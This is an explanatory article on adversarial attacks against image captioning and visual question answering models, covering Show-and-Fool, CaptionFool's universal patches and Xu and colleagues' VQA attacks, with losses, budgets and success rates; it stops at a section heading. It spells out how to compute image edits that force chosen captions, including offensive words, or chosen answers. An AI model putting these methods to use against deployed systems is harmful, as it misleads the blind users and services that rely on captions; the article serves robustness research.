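# Adversarial perturbations against image captioning and visual question answering: how small edits change captions and answers

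## How captioning and question-answering models read an image, and what counts as a small edit

Image captioning systems automatically write descriptions of pictures, and visual question answering (VQA) systems answer ordinary-language questions about them. Both describe photographs to blind people and help search engines find pictures by their content. Most of these systems now run on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and produce text.

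Captioning and question-answering models can fail after changes to the input that a person would hardly notice or would think harmless. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers first studied such perturbations in image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In 2017, two groups attacked models that also handle language. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, presented Show-and-Fool, an attack that makes a captioning model write a sentence the attacker chose. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, attacked VQA models and a model that captions separate regions of an image. Blur, bad framing or a reworded question can produce similar errors without an attacker.

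### From pixels to words

A computer stores a photograph of a red mug beside a milk carton as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 numbers. The first part of the model, the image encoder, turns these numbers into vectors (lists of numbers) that the language part can use.

Most current encoders first cut the picture into square patches. In the notation of *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026), a picture of H by W pixels cut into patches P pixels wide has N = HW/P² patches, so patches 14 pixels wide divide the mug photograph into 256. Vo (2026) describes the next steps in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on VLMs. The encoder flattens each patch into a row of numbers and maps that row to a vector. The vectors then pass through layers of self-attention, in which each vector takes in information from the others. After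 these layers, the vector for the patch with the mug's handle also reflects the rest of the scene. An edit to one corner of a picture can therefore alter the vectors for all of it.

Large pictures produce many patch vectors, so some models combine them. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 turns a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patch vectors, then averages them down to 256. The open Qwen3-VL models, which the Qwen Team presented in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), merge each two-by-two block of vectors into one and let the total vary with the size of the picture. Other models, including the one in *Molmo2* (2026), split or resize the picture into fixed-size crops before encoding it. The encoder therefore doesn't always receive the exact pixels that an attacker edited, and resizing can weaken a finely computed change.

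A connector then fits the vectors to the language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a model with one of the simplest connectors. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, a family of image and text encoders trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. LLaVA multiplies each image vector by a single learned matrix to produce a visual token, a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model processes the visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the prompt.

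In VQA, the question enters at this point, as text placed before or after the visual tokens. The encoder in this design never receives the question, so the mug photograph yields the same visual tokens whether the user asks about the mug's colour or the number of cartons. Captioning works the same way, except that an instruction such as "describe the image briefly" replaces the question. A perturbation that corrupts the visual tokens can therefore spoil a caption and the answers to many questions at once.

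The language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. After "A red", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; "mug" should score high and "bus" low. The model adds the selected token to the sequence and repeats the calculation. If an edit to the picture changes that choice from "mug" to "bus", the model also conditions every later word on "bus", and the sentence may well go on to mention a street.

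Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines which visual information reaches the language model. How much of an error starts in the encoder has to be measured. Many VLMs start from the same few published encoders, which gives attackers a common target.

### The older design

The first attacks targeted a different architecture. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) joined a convolutional network, which passes small learned filters over the picture, to a recurrent network, which writes the sentence while carrying a memory from word to word. The convolutional network, already trained to classify images, compressed the picture into one vector, which the recurrent network received once, before the first word. Supplying the vector again at every step gave worse results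 because the network then overfitted to noise in the image. To choose a sentence, the system kept the 20 most probable partial captions at each step and extended them until it reached a special stop word.

Its range was narrow by present standards, since 80% of its top captions appeared word for word in the training data. VQA models of the period were even narrower. They typically ran the question through a separate recurrent network, combined the result with the image features, and picked an answer from a fixed list of candidates.

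Today's systems replace the classifier-trained convolutional network with a CLIP-type encoder, the single image vector with hundreds of visual tokens, and the small recurrent network with a large language model. Each word still depends on the image and the words before it. The computation from pixels to word probabilities is also still differentiable, and attackers rely on this to calculate how a tiny change in any pixel affects the probability of any word.

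### Four kinds of edit

Computed pixel perturbations change many pixel values by tiny amounts, in a pattern worked out for a particular model and usually for a particular picture. Blur and noise are applied without regard to the model. Random noise can be as large as a computed perturbation and do far less harm, because the computed pattern shifts each value in the direction that most increases the model's error. Cropping, whether deliberate or accidental, removes part of the picture. Wording changes alter the question or the accompanying caption and leave the pixels unchanged.

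*Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the range within two of these kinds. Its 17 image edits, each applied at five levels of severity, include Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, but not cropping. Its 16 text edits range from changing single characters to rewriting whole sentences. One imitates scanning errors, turning "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples" into "An 0range metal bowl strainer filled with app1es". Another replaces "metal" with "alloy", and a third rewrites the sentence in the passive.

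Any of these edits may remove the evidence for the right answer, so whether an edit is harmless depends on the question as much as on the edit. Suppose the milk carton carries a best-before date, and someone blurs the photograph until the date is unreadable. The answer to "What colour is the mug?" is still red, and a model that now replies "blue" has made a mistake. But the right reply to "What is the date on the carton?" is now that the date is unreadable, and a test that still uses the old date as the correct answer will count that reply as an error. Similarly, if a crop removes the carton, "a red mug on a table" becomes a complete caption, but it scores worse against a reference caption that mentions milk.

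For text, Qiu and colleagues tried to control this automatically. They compared vectors for the original and edited sentences, tried a new edit whenever the similarity fell below a threshold, and dropped the sentence after 100 failed attempts. But an edited sentence can pass this check and still describe the image less accurately than the original. One of their examples inserts "old" before "orange metal bowl strainer", which the photograph may not support.

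### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. One step is then 1/255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to any single value. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can raise or lower each red, green and blue value by up to eight steps.

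The L∞ norm of the perturbation is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 150,528 values of the mug photograph change by 8/255, the L2 norm is (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2, which is the largest L2 norm possible under an L∞ limit of 8/255.

Limits on the two norms allow very different edits. Turning a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white changes only 147 values, each by the full range, for an L2 norm of about 12.1. This is about the same as the L2 norm of the faint change spread over the whole photograph, but the white square is easy to see, and its L∞ norm is 1, about 32 times the budget.

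L2 figures also depend on the image's size and pixel scale. At 896 by 896 pixels, the same budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of about 48.7. Chen and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance compared with a scale from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues set a limit of 20 on the root-mean-square change, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. That number makes sense only on a scale from 0 to 255, where a budget of 8/255 allows a root-mean-square change of at most 8. Their limit is therefore at least two and a half times looser by this measure, and it doesn't directly cap the change to any single pixel.

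Cropping and rewording have no ε. One can calculate a norm for blur, but it is a poor measure of what a viewer can still make out.

### Computing a perturbation

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the basis of both an attack and a way of training sturdier models. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from some reference text. For a caption, the usual loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of its words, which is low when the model finds the caption likely. The attacker then repeats three steps:

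1. Run the picture through the model and compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value rose.
2. Move every value by a small fixed amount, say 2/255, in the direction that shifts the loss as desired.
3. Project the result back into the permitted range: wherever a value has drifted more than ε from the original, or outside 0 to 1, return it to the nearest limit.

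With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a value that moves in the same direction every round reaches its limit after four rounds. Later rounds mostly adjust values whose gradient has changed sign. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step as large as the budget, and *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes PGD as its multi-step variant.

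Some attacks replace the hard limit on the size of the perturbation with a penalty. Chen and colleagues add the perturbation's squared L2 norm to the quantity they minimise, which favours the smallest change that works. Xu and colleagues penalise distance only near or beyond their limit, so below that point the search can enlarge the perturbation to make the false answer more probable. A reported size may therefore be a limit set in advance or an average over the perturbations the attack found.

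An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, so it raises the model's loss on the correct caption. A targeted attack aims for a specific wrong output, such as "a dog on a sofa" for the mug photograph, by lowering the loss on that caption. Targeted attacks are generally harder because nearly all wrong captions also count as failures.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which the attacker has in a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. A common approach is then to compute the perturbation on an open model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the closed one. If it does, the perturbation is said to transfer. White-box results show how fragile a model is in the worst case, but they do not by themselves show that an outsider could fool a commercial service whose weights are secret.

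### Scoring captions and answers

The strictest test of a targeted caption attack is exact match, used by Chen and colleagues, which requires the model to output the chosen sentence word for word. Xu and colleagues call this test over-conservative because it rejects a caption that means the same in slightly different words, and they also report a looser test.

Looser tests use standard captioning scores, which compare a caption with reference sentences that people wrote. BLEU measures precision, the share of the caption's words and short word sequences that also occur in the references. BLEU-4 takes the geometric average of this share over sequences of one to four words and lowers the score of captions that are too short. METEOR also matches words by stem or synonym, and it gives weight to how much of the reference the caption covers. CIDEr compares a caption with several people's descriptions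 and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset, so "milk carton" counts for more than "on a".

None of these scores uses the image. Suppose the only reference caption is "a red mug next to a carton of milk on a table". The caption "a blue mug next to a carton of milk on a table" is false but gets a BLEU-4 of about 83 out of 100. "Breakfast things left out in a kitchen" may be true, but it gets zero because it shares only the word "a" with the reference. A lower score after an edit can therefore mean that the new caption describes things that are not in the image, or only that it uses different words or describes another part of the scene.

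Automatic caption scores can disagree with human judgment, as Vinyals and colleagues found with their own system. On the COCO dataset of everyday photographs, their model scored 27.7 on BLEU-4, while human captions scored 21.7. On CIDEr, the two were nearly equal, at 85.5 and 85.4. But when people rated captions for another dataset, Flickr8k, on a scale of 1 to 4, the model's captions averaged 2.37 and the human captions 3.89. Studies that count false objects in captions, or ask people to judge the captions, therefore give firmer evidence of harm than a drop in BLEU does.

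Short answers are easier to grade, though they too vary. *VQA* (2015), the paper that introduced the standard dataset for the task, collected ten answers to each question from ten different people and scored a model's answer as follows:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

If six people call the mug "red", two "dark red", one "maroon" and one "brown", then "red" gets full credit, "dark red" two thirds and "maroon" one third. The rule allows for more than one right answer, such as "gray" and "light gray", an example from *Component Analysis for Visual Question Answering Architectures* (2020). It suits older models that choose from a fixed list of answers better than newer models that answer in sentences. "The mug is red" matches none of the ten answers, so it scores zero unless the tester first shortens it to "red". Some tests also report exact-match accuracy, which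 counts only one reference answer as correct. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) describes both measures.

For ordinary flaws such as blur, studies usually report how far the score drops from its value on clean images. Qiu and colleagues divide this drop by the clean score, so a fall from 80 to 60 counts as 25%. For attacks, studies usually report the success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion, and these criteria differ widely. Chen and colleagues require the model's top caption to be identical to the target. In their tests on region captions, Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of the model's five top-ranked captions scores above 0.15 on METEOR against the target. A 95% success rate is therefore a much stronger result under the first criterion than under the second.

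## Making a captioning model write a chosen sentence

Chen and colleagues tested Show-and-Fool on Show-and-Tell, which Vinyals and colleagues designed in 2014, with the Inception-v3 convolutional network as the image encoder. The model correctly captioned a photograph of a red stop sign. After an attack that left the photograph looking the same, it wrote the target caption, "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed".

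Unlike a classifier, a captioning model has no fixed list of labels for an attack to target. Treating every possible sentence as a label would create more classes than there are training images, so the attack needs a loss computed word by word.

### The objective

The attack searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

c · loss(I + δ) + ‖δ‖₂²

where I is the original image and every value of I + δ must stay between −1 and 1. The loss falls as the model's caption approaches the target. The constant c sets its weight against the squared L2 norm of the perturbation: a large c makes success more likely but allows a larger change. For each image, Chen and colleagues start at c = 1 and multiply by ten until the attack succeeds. They then narrow the range between values that fail and values that work, over five rounds of search. A run of 1,000 gradient steps took about 38 seconds on a single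 graphics card.

Show-and-Fool keeps pixel values valid with a change of variable instead of the projection step in projected gradient descent. It sets y = arctanh(I), where I is the original image, and writes the attacked image as tanh(w + y). Since tanh turns any real number into one between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image, so the optimiser can search over w freely. Setting w = 0 gives the original image. For example, a pixel value of 0.6 has y ≈ 0.693. Setting w = 0.01 raises the value to about 0.606, and even w = 5 only raises it to just under 1.

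### The loss for a whole caption

Before a captioning model computes probabilities, it gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The word with the highest logit at a position also has the highest probability there. It is therefore enough for each target word to beat all its rivals at its own position, and the loss measures how far it is from doing so:

loss = Σₜ max( −κ, [highest logit of any other word at t] − [logit of the target word at t] )

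The sum runs over the words of the target caption. Once a target word leads every other candidate by the margin κ, increasing its lead no longer changes the sum. Chen and colleagues write this margin as ε, although it is unrelated to the perturbation budget, and set it to 1 in their main experiments.

Take the photograph of the red mug and the target "a dog sleeps", with invented logits:

| Target word | Its logit | Best rival | Rival's logit | Difference | Term in the loss |
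|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9.0 | the | 6.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| dog | 4.0 | red | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| sleeps | 5.1 | sits | 5.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The loss is 3.3, and the lowest possible value is −3. The word "a" already leads by more than the margin, so only "dog" and "sleeps" contribute to the loss gradient. Suppose that after some steps "dog" leads "red" by 0.6 and the other two words lead by more than 1. The loss is then −2.6. Every target word now ranks first, but the attack continues to increase the lead of "dog" until it reaches 1 or the growing size of the perturbation outweighs the gain.

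When the model computes the logits for "sleeps", it receives "a dog" as the preceding words, even if it would still write "a red" on its own. The prediction at each position can therefore improve before the model gets the earlier words right.

Chen and colleagues also tried the usual caption loss, the negative log-probability of the target sentence, and it worked about as well on these models. They recommend the logit version for general use because some defences make the gradients of probabilities vanish.

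### The loss for keywords

An attacker may only want certain words to appear, in any order. For each keyword, Show-and-Fool computes the same margin at every position and keeps the smallest, which comes from the position where the keyword is closest to being the top-scoring word. It then adds up these minima across the keywords.

This fails when two keywords compete for one position. Suppose the keywords are "dog" and "cat", and at the second position "dog" has a logit of 7.0, "cat" has 6.8, and every other word has a much lower logit. The two loss terms are −0.2 and 0.2, which sum to zero, so the attack appears nearly finished. But the caption can begin with only one of "a dog" and "a cat".

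Chen and colleagues add a gate that replaces the margin at a position with a very large number if another keyword already ranks first there. The minimum for "cat" must then come from another position, perhaps the fifth, where "cat" trails the top-ranked word by 3.1. The loss rises to 2.9, and minimizing it now pushes "cat" into a later position.

The keyword attack has no target sentence, so it uses the model's own caption as the preceding words. It starts with the caption that the model gave the original image and replaces it with the model's current caption after every five steps. In one example, an attack with the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" changed the caption of a cake on a table to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee", with the model supplying the other words.

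### Results on 1,000 photographs

Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from COCO's validation set. The target for each image was a caption that the same model had written for another image, and the keywords were nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs from such a caption. This ensured that the model could write the targets. A whole-caption attack succeeded only if the new caption matched the target exactly, while a keyword attack succeeded if the caption contained every keyword.

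| Target | Success, logit loss | Mean L2 | Success, log-probability loss | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |

With either loss, targeting two or three keywords required a larger average change to the image than targeting a complete sentence. The sentence attack specifies each word's position, while the keyword attack has to find positions for its words during the optimization.

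Inception-v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 colour values. An L2 norm of 2.213 over that many values is a root-mean-square change of 2.213 / √268,203, or about 0.0043 per value. On a scale from −1 to 1, one of the 255 steps between colour values is 2/255, or about 0.0078. The average change is therefore a little over half a step, about a fifteenth of what a budget of 8/255 would allow, though some pixels will have changed by more. Saving the attacked image in whole steps would round off much of the perturbation, so an attacker who had to deliver a file would probably need a somewhat larger perturbation.

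Most failed attacks still came close to their target. The whole-caption attack failed on 4.2% of images, and for these the model's top five captions scored about 0.40 on METEOR against the target once c reached 10. Raising c to 10,000 increased the mean L2 from 3.4 to 23.3 but brought the captions no closer to the target. Where the three-keyword attack failed, the captions still contained about 1.6 of the three words on average at the largest c.

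Chen and colleagues then tried the perturbations on Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioning model with an attention mechanism that weights different parts of the image for each word. Because two models rarely word a caption identically, they measured similarity with METEOR instead of counting exact matches. At the weakest setting (c = 10, κ = 1, mean L2 3.3), Show-Attend-and-Tell's captions scored 0.138 against the targets and 0.201 against its own captions for the unaltered images, so they had moved only partway toward the targets. At the strongest setting (c = 1,000, κ = 10), the scores were 0.232 against the targets and 0.110 against the original captions. The two models' captions for the same clean image score 0.300 against each other, which is a reasonable ceiling for this test.

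That transfer required a mean L2 of 21.8, ten times the white-box figure, or more than five steps per value. Both models used Inception-v3 and were trained on the same COCO images, although fine-tuning had given their encoders different weights. The result is therefore weak evidence about a service whose encoder the attacker does not know. Chen and colleagues also report success on a third model, NeuralTalk2, at a mean L2 of 38. They give a METEOR score of 0.473 "between the original and transferred adversarial captions". If "original" means the captions of the clean images, a score that high would indicate that the captions changed rather little.

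### Fixing words in their places

In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) specified the words at some positions in the caption and left the other positions open. (A different team attacked region captions in 2017.) For a photograph of a double-decker bus, they set the target "A bird is … over a … of water", and the model wrote "A bird is sitting over a truck of water".

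The probability of such a partial caption is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that fit it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two gaps allow 100 million sentences, too many to add up. Xu, Wu and colleagues tried two ways around this:

- **Expectation maximisation** alternates between two steps. It estimates which words are likely in the gaps given the current image, and then alters the image to raise the probability of the required words, averaging over the three likeliest words for each gap.
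- **A structural support vector machine** fills each gap with the model's preferred word. It then finds the strongest rival caption, favouring rivals that get the required words wrong, and alters the image until the target scores higher.

They tested both on 1,000 COCO images with five targets each. Against Show-Attend-and-Tell, expectation maximisation produced the exact complete caption in 4,963 of 5,000 cases (99.3%). The perturbations had a mean L2 norm of 4.28 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or about 8.6 on the scale Chen and colleagues used.

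Leaving some words free made the attack less reliable. With three free words, expectation maximisation fell to 56.0% and the support vector method fell from 98.1% to 75.3%. A free word can differ from what the attack assumed, which changes the probabilities of the required words after it.

Both methods did much worse on Show-and-Tell, succeeding on 44.0% and 49.2% of complete captions. Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the older design, which takes in the image only once and so gives it less direct influence on later words. The success rate did fall from the beginning of the sentence to the end. But the design can't be the whole explanation. On another trained copy of Show-and-Tell, the one that Show-and-Fool's code attacks, expectation maximisation reached 71.3%, and Chen and colleagues had reported 95.8% for their own method.

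In a direct comparison on that copy, Show-and-Fool's margin loss reached 65.9%. Xu, Wu and colleagues used one fixed trade-off between loss and perturbation size for every image, while Chen and colleagues had searched for the best trade-off, c, for each image. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 65.9% and 95.8%. Xu, Wu and colleagues say that the comparison does not settle which method is better.

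They also point out that Chen and colleagues derive their loss by dropping the term that normalises the probabilities as if it were constant, although it changes with the perturbation. This matters for a simpler loss, which only raises the target words' logits and reached 52.3% in the same comparison. It does not affect the margin loss, because the term is the same for both words at a position and cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other.

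The choice of target sentence matters more for what an attacker could do. When Xu, Wu and colleagues targeted passive sentences such as "A bike is ridden by a man with a dog", only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced them. None of their three models produced a relative clause such as "a frisbee which is orange". They show only two images, so this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it suggests that the high success rates hold for the kinds of sentences a model already writes. When they used an untargeted attack, which only lowered the probability of the correct caption, on a tennis photograph, the model wrote "A girl" followed by "green" over and over.

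### Attacking the image encoder alone

All of these attacks compute gradients through the language part of the model as well as the encoder. As a control, Chen and colleagues tested whether an ordinary attack on an image classifier would be enough. They used two standard methods to make Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong label to each of 800 ImageNet images, and both methods succeeded on every image. They then gave the altered images to Show-and-Tell and counted a success if the caption contained any word from the target label or from up to five levels of broader categories above it. For the label "broccoli", a caption that mentioned "vegetable" or "food" would count.

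Even by this loose standard, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 22.4% of the time, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.87, and an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method succeeded 34.5% of the time, with a mean L2 distortion of 15.6. The attacks may have changed the captions more often, since the test only counted changes towards the target label.

The captioning model doesn't use the classifier's label. It uses the 2,048 features that Inception-v3 extracts from an image before computing class scores. To change the label to "broccoli", an attacker only has to make one weighted sum of these features larger than the sums for the other labels. A small shift in the right direction is enough, and it can leave most of the information about the scene intact. The recurrent network was trained on all the features, so its caption may still mention a stop sign. The classifier attack also doesn't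 optimize for any particular words in the caption.

Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, attacked those features directly. The attacker picks a second image with the desired caption, then perturbs the original image until its features resemble the second's. The loss is the squared distance between the two feature vectors. If the vectors match closely enough, the language part receives nearly the same input and writes nearly the same caption. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but no knowledge of the language part.

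Aafaq and colleagues trained a generator, a network that outputs the perturbation, for images of one class and a target image from another. On Show-and-Tell, captions matched the target exactly in 31.9% of cases at the smallest setting and 64.1% at the largest, where the mean L2 was 6.6. Elsewhere the paper gives 66.7% for what seems to be the same test. If a METEOR score above 0.15 counts as success, the range is 71.3% to 90.1%. Results on Show-Attend-and-Tell were slightly better.

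This is far higher than the classifier attacks achieved, and the test was stricter. It is still well below Show-and-Fool's 95.8%, even with a perturbation three times as large. The gap gives a rough idea of how much an attacker loses by not knowing the language part. The attacker also has less control, because the caption must be one the model would write for an existing image. Later attacks on VLMs use the same approach against image encoders that many models share.

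### One change for any photograph

The older captioning models have gone out of use, but the target-sentence attack still works on their successors. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested it on the VLM LLaVA with its standard CLIP encoder, using 25 COCO images and three target captions for each. With gradients through the whole model, the attack came close to 100% success at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

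Such an attack computes a new perturbation for each picture. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) looked for a single change that would work on any picture. The target was BLIP, a 2022 captioning model that uses transformers for both image and text. BLIP takes images of 384 by 384 pixels and cuts them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

CaptionFool adapts a classifier attack that Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Patch-Fool*. It starts with a batch of photographs and a target of the form "a picture of a …". For each photograph, it finds the patches that receive the most attention inside the encoder, and it selects the positions that come up most often across the batch. It then optimises one pattern for those positions to raise the probability of the target text on every photograph and to draw the encoder's attention to the altered patches. Parekh used 20 photographs from the Flickr30k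 dataset to build each pattern and tested it on 50 COCO images not used in the optimisation.

The reported average success rate with seven patches altered, about 1.2% of the image, was 94% for ordinary words such as "balloon" and "pillow", 96% for offensive words and 95% for offensive slang. The averages fell to between 78% and 89% with five patches and between 46% and 61% with three. Some of these averages are higher than the figures for individual words support. The eleven offensive words in the published table average 93% with seven patches, compared with the reported 96%, and 45% with three, compared with the reported 61%.

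*CaptionFool* claims control over "arbitrary target captions", but its targets differ only by a single word or short term. The paper does not define success. One of its examples is the caption "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle" for the target word "bottle", so apparently the word only had to appear somewhere in the caption. That would make the test closer to Show-and-Fool's one-keyword attack than to its exact-caption attack.

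The change is almost certainly visible, since seven strongly altered blocks would stand out in most photographs, though a viewer might take them for a fault in the file. Parekh describes the small number of patches as a way to keep the change imperceptible, but a small area can still be conspicuous. Patch-Fool sets no limit on how far a pixel inside a chosen patch may change, and Fu and colleagues compare the result to a damaged spot on a camera sensor. In their tests, altering one patch without a limit reduced the accuracy of a small transformer classifier to 6.3%, but limiting each value to a change of 8/255 reduced it only to 66.8%.

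Parekh also tried scattering the altered pixels to make the image look more natural, but this required changing far more of the image. With about 20% of pixels altered, success rates on six test words ranged from 6% to 82%. All six rose above 80% only when about 35% of pixels were altered.

CaptionFool needs BLIP's weights and attention values to compute its pattern, and Parekh tested no other model. An attacker with that access could compute one pattern and paste it onto any number of pictures, whereas Show-and-Fool has to run a new search for each image.

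## Making a model give a chosen answer to a question

An attack on a VQA model has to deal with a question as well as a picture. Xu and colleagues examined how much difference this makes. Their paper appeared in September 2017, about three months before Show-and-Fool, so Show-and-Fool can be called first only for captions of whole images.

The attacks targeted two models, MCB and N2NMN, that scored about equally on the standard VQA benchmark but worked differently. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, runs every question through the same network. N2NMN assembles a different network for each question out of smaller modules. Both use attention, weighting the regions of the image according to the question. VQA models at the time chose from a fixed list of answers, typically the 3,000 most common in the training data.

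Other researchers had just reported that perturbations computed to fool image classifiers failed against object detectors, which locate things as well as naming them. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether attention, or a network assembled for each question, would similarly protect visual question answering models.

### Three terms and a distance limit

The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then searches for an altered image that minimises

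−log p(target) + [log K + log p(current answer)] + 10 · max(0, d − 18)

K is the number of possible answers, and d is the root-mean-square change in pixel values on a 0–255 scale. The bracketed term applies only while the model's current answer differs from the target.

The first term falls as the false answer becomes more probable. Reducing the bracketed term lowers the probability of whichever answer currently ranks first, and the constant log K only keeps that term from going negative. Suppose the question is "What colour is the mug?", the target is "blue", and the model gives "red" a probability of 0.90 and "blue" 0.01. With 3,000 possible answers, the first term is 4.6 and the bracketed term is 7.9, for a total of 12.5. Once "blue" reaches 0.60 and ranks first, the bracketed term drops out and the total is 0.5.

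The distance term is zero until d, the size of the change to the picture, reaches 18. It adds 10 to the total at 19 and more than 20 past the limit of 20. If the picture is unaltered, the total is at most log K, or about 8, plus the target's starting loss. This sum is below 20 when the target's starting probability is above about six in a million, so the lowest possible total then lies within the limit.

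A root-mean-square change of 20 could mean that every colour value moves by 20 steps, about 8% of the full range, or that a quarter of the values move by 40 steps and the rest stay the same. The perturbations Xu and colleagues found averaged less than 10, or under 4% of the range, and the researchers judged the altered pictures hard to tell from the originals.

That average may be many times the roughly half a step that Show-and-Fool needed, but the comparison may overstate how much change the VQA attack needs. The search starts from the photograph plus random noise of up to 20 steps per value, which has a root-mean-square size of about 11.5. Some of this noise may remain in the final image, since the distance term is zero below 18 and so doesn't penalize noise of that size.

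### Control over the answer

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test on 100 hand-picked combinations of image, question and false answer. Both models answered every question correctly on the original image, and every false answer was plausible for its question. The attack made both models give the false answer in all 100 cases, nearly always with a probability above 0.7.

A larger test combined 6,000 question-answer pairs with five images, for 30,000 cases. Depending on the image, the attack succeeded in 94.7% to 95.2% of cases on MCB and 94.3% to 96.2% on N2NMN. The older Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate was less than one percentage point lower on every image, so the new objective mainly made the models more confident in the false answer.

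In this larger test, the questions often had nothing to do with the picture. *Supplemental material to “Fooling Vision and Language Models”* reports that MCB answered "plane" when asked "Where is the boy's shadow?" about one unaltered image. The 30,000 cases therefore measure control over the model's output, while the 100 hand-picked cases show the attack replacing right answers with wrong ones. The scoring also counted near misses as failures. When the target for the shadow question was "to left", both models failed on all five altered images because they answered "left".

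The choice of image hardly affected whether the attack succeeded. In a further test with ten question-answer pairs and 5,000 images, the attack succeeded on every image for nine pairs and on none for the tenth. The failed pair differed between the models, and for N2NMN it was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the answer "japan".

N2NMN, which assembles a network for each question, gave the false answers somewhat lower probabilities than MCB did, but the attack succeeded almost as often. Attention didn't protect the models either. In one example, both models attended mostly to a stop sign in the original picture. After the attack, their attention moved to a street sign, and the answer changed to a one-way sign. In another, it moved from railway tracks to windows that resembled those of a bus.

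The objective has no term for attention, but its gradient passes through the attention weights, so the attack can shift them whenever that makes the target answer more likely. Xu and colleagues show attention maps for only three images, which is too few to tell how often a shift in attention causes the wrong answer.

### True regions with false captions

Xu and colleagues also attacked DenseCap, a model that proposes 1,000 regions in a picture, ranks them by confidence and generates a caption for each. DenseCap's training loss has four terms for the regions and one for the captions. The attack uses the same loss but replaces every caption with one false sentence. Minimising this loss keeps the regions in place while changing their captions. In one picture, DenseCap still located the plates correctly but labelled them all "a window on a building".

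With five target captions and 1,000 photographs, the attack failed in only 17 of 5,000 cases, all with the target "white clouds in blue sky". With 1,000 target captions and five photographs, it succeeded about 97% of the time. These rates use a loose criterion, which counts an attack as successful if any of the top five captions resembles the target. For the target "this is an outside scene", the top caption was "a scene outside", but another of the five was "a train is on the tracks". For three of the five target captions, the top caption matched the target exactly in more than half of the photographs.

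### Answers that do not fit the question

The attack usually failed when the false answer was the wrong type for the question. Xu and colleagues paired questions with answers to other kinds of question, such as a number for a question about colour. On these pairs, the attack succeeded 7.8% of the time on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN.

They also tried to make MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?", but every attack they tested failed. After their own attack, MCB's top answer was "yes", with a probability of 4.2%, followed by "middle" and "on wall".

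Xu and colleagues attribute this limit to the language prior, the model's learned tendency to favour answers that went with similar questions in training. The attack changes only the image, so the prior still lowers the target's score. As a simplification, suppose each answer's score is the sum of one part from the question and one from the image. The animal question might give "dog" 5 and "partly" −12. If a perturbation can shift the image part by at most 7 in either direction, it can lower "dog" to −2 but raise "partly" only to −5.

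The example with "partly" fits this account only in part, since "yes" and "middle" aren't animals either. The attack stopped the model from giving a sensible type of answer, but couldn't make the chosen answer its top one. Rarity probably plays a role too, because the question-answer pairs that resisted attack tended to be uncommon in the training data.

N2NMN appears to have a stronger prior than MCB. It uses fewer distinct answers and tends to give ones that suit the question whatever the image contains. Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason some targets were harder to reach on N2NMN. If so, some of its resistance comes from using the image less, which is a poor way to make a VQA model reliable.

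### When the attacker does not know the question

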